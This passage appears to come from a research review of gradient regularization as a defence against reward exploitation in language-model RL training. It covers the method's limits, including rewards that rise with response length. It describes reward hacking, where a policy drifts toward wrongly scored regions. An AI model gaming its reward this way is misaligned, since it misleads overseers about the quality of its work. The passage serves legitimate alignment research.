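Gradient regularization addresses exploitation but doesn't limit how far the policy drifts. Ackermann and colleagues did not test whether it preserves skills outside the training task. They caution that it could favor a broad region where the reward is wrong, making a small gradient falsely reassuring. A reward that rises smoothly with length may be such a case, because each added sentence changes the score only a little. Their theory also assumes continuous actions, but language models generate discrete tokens, so the support for the method is mainly experimental. The largest model in these experiments had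 3 billion parameters.
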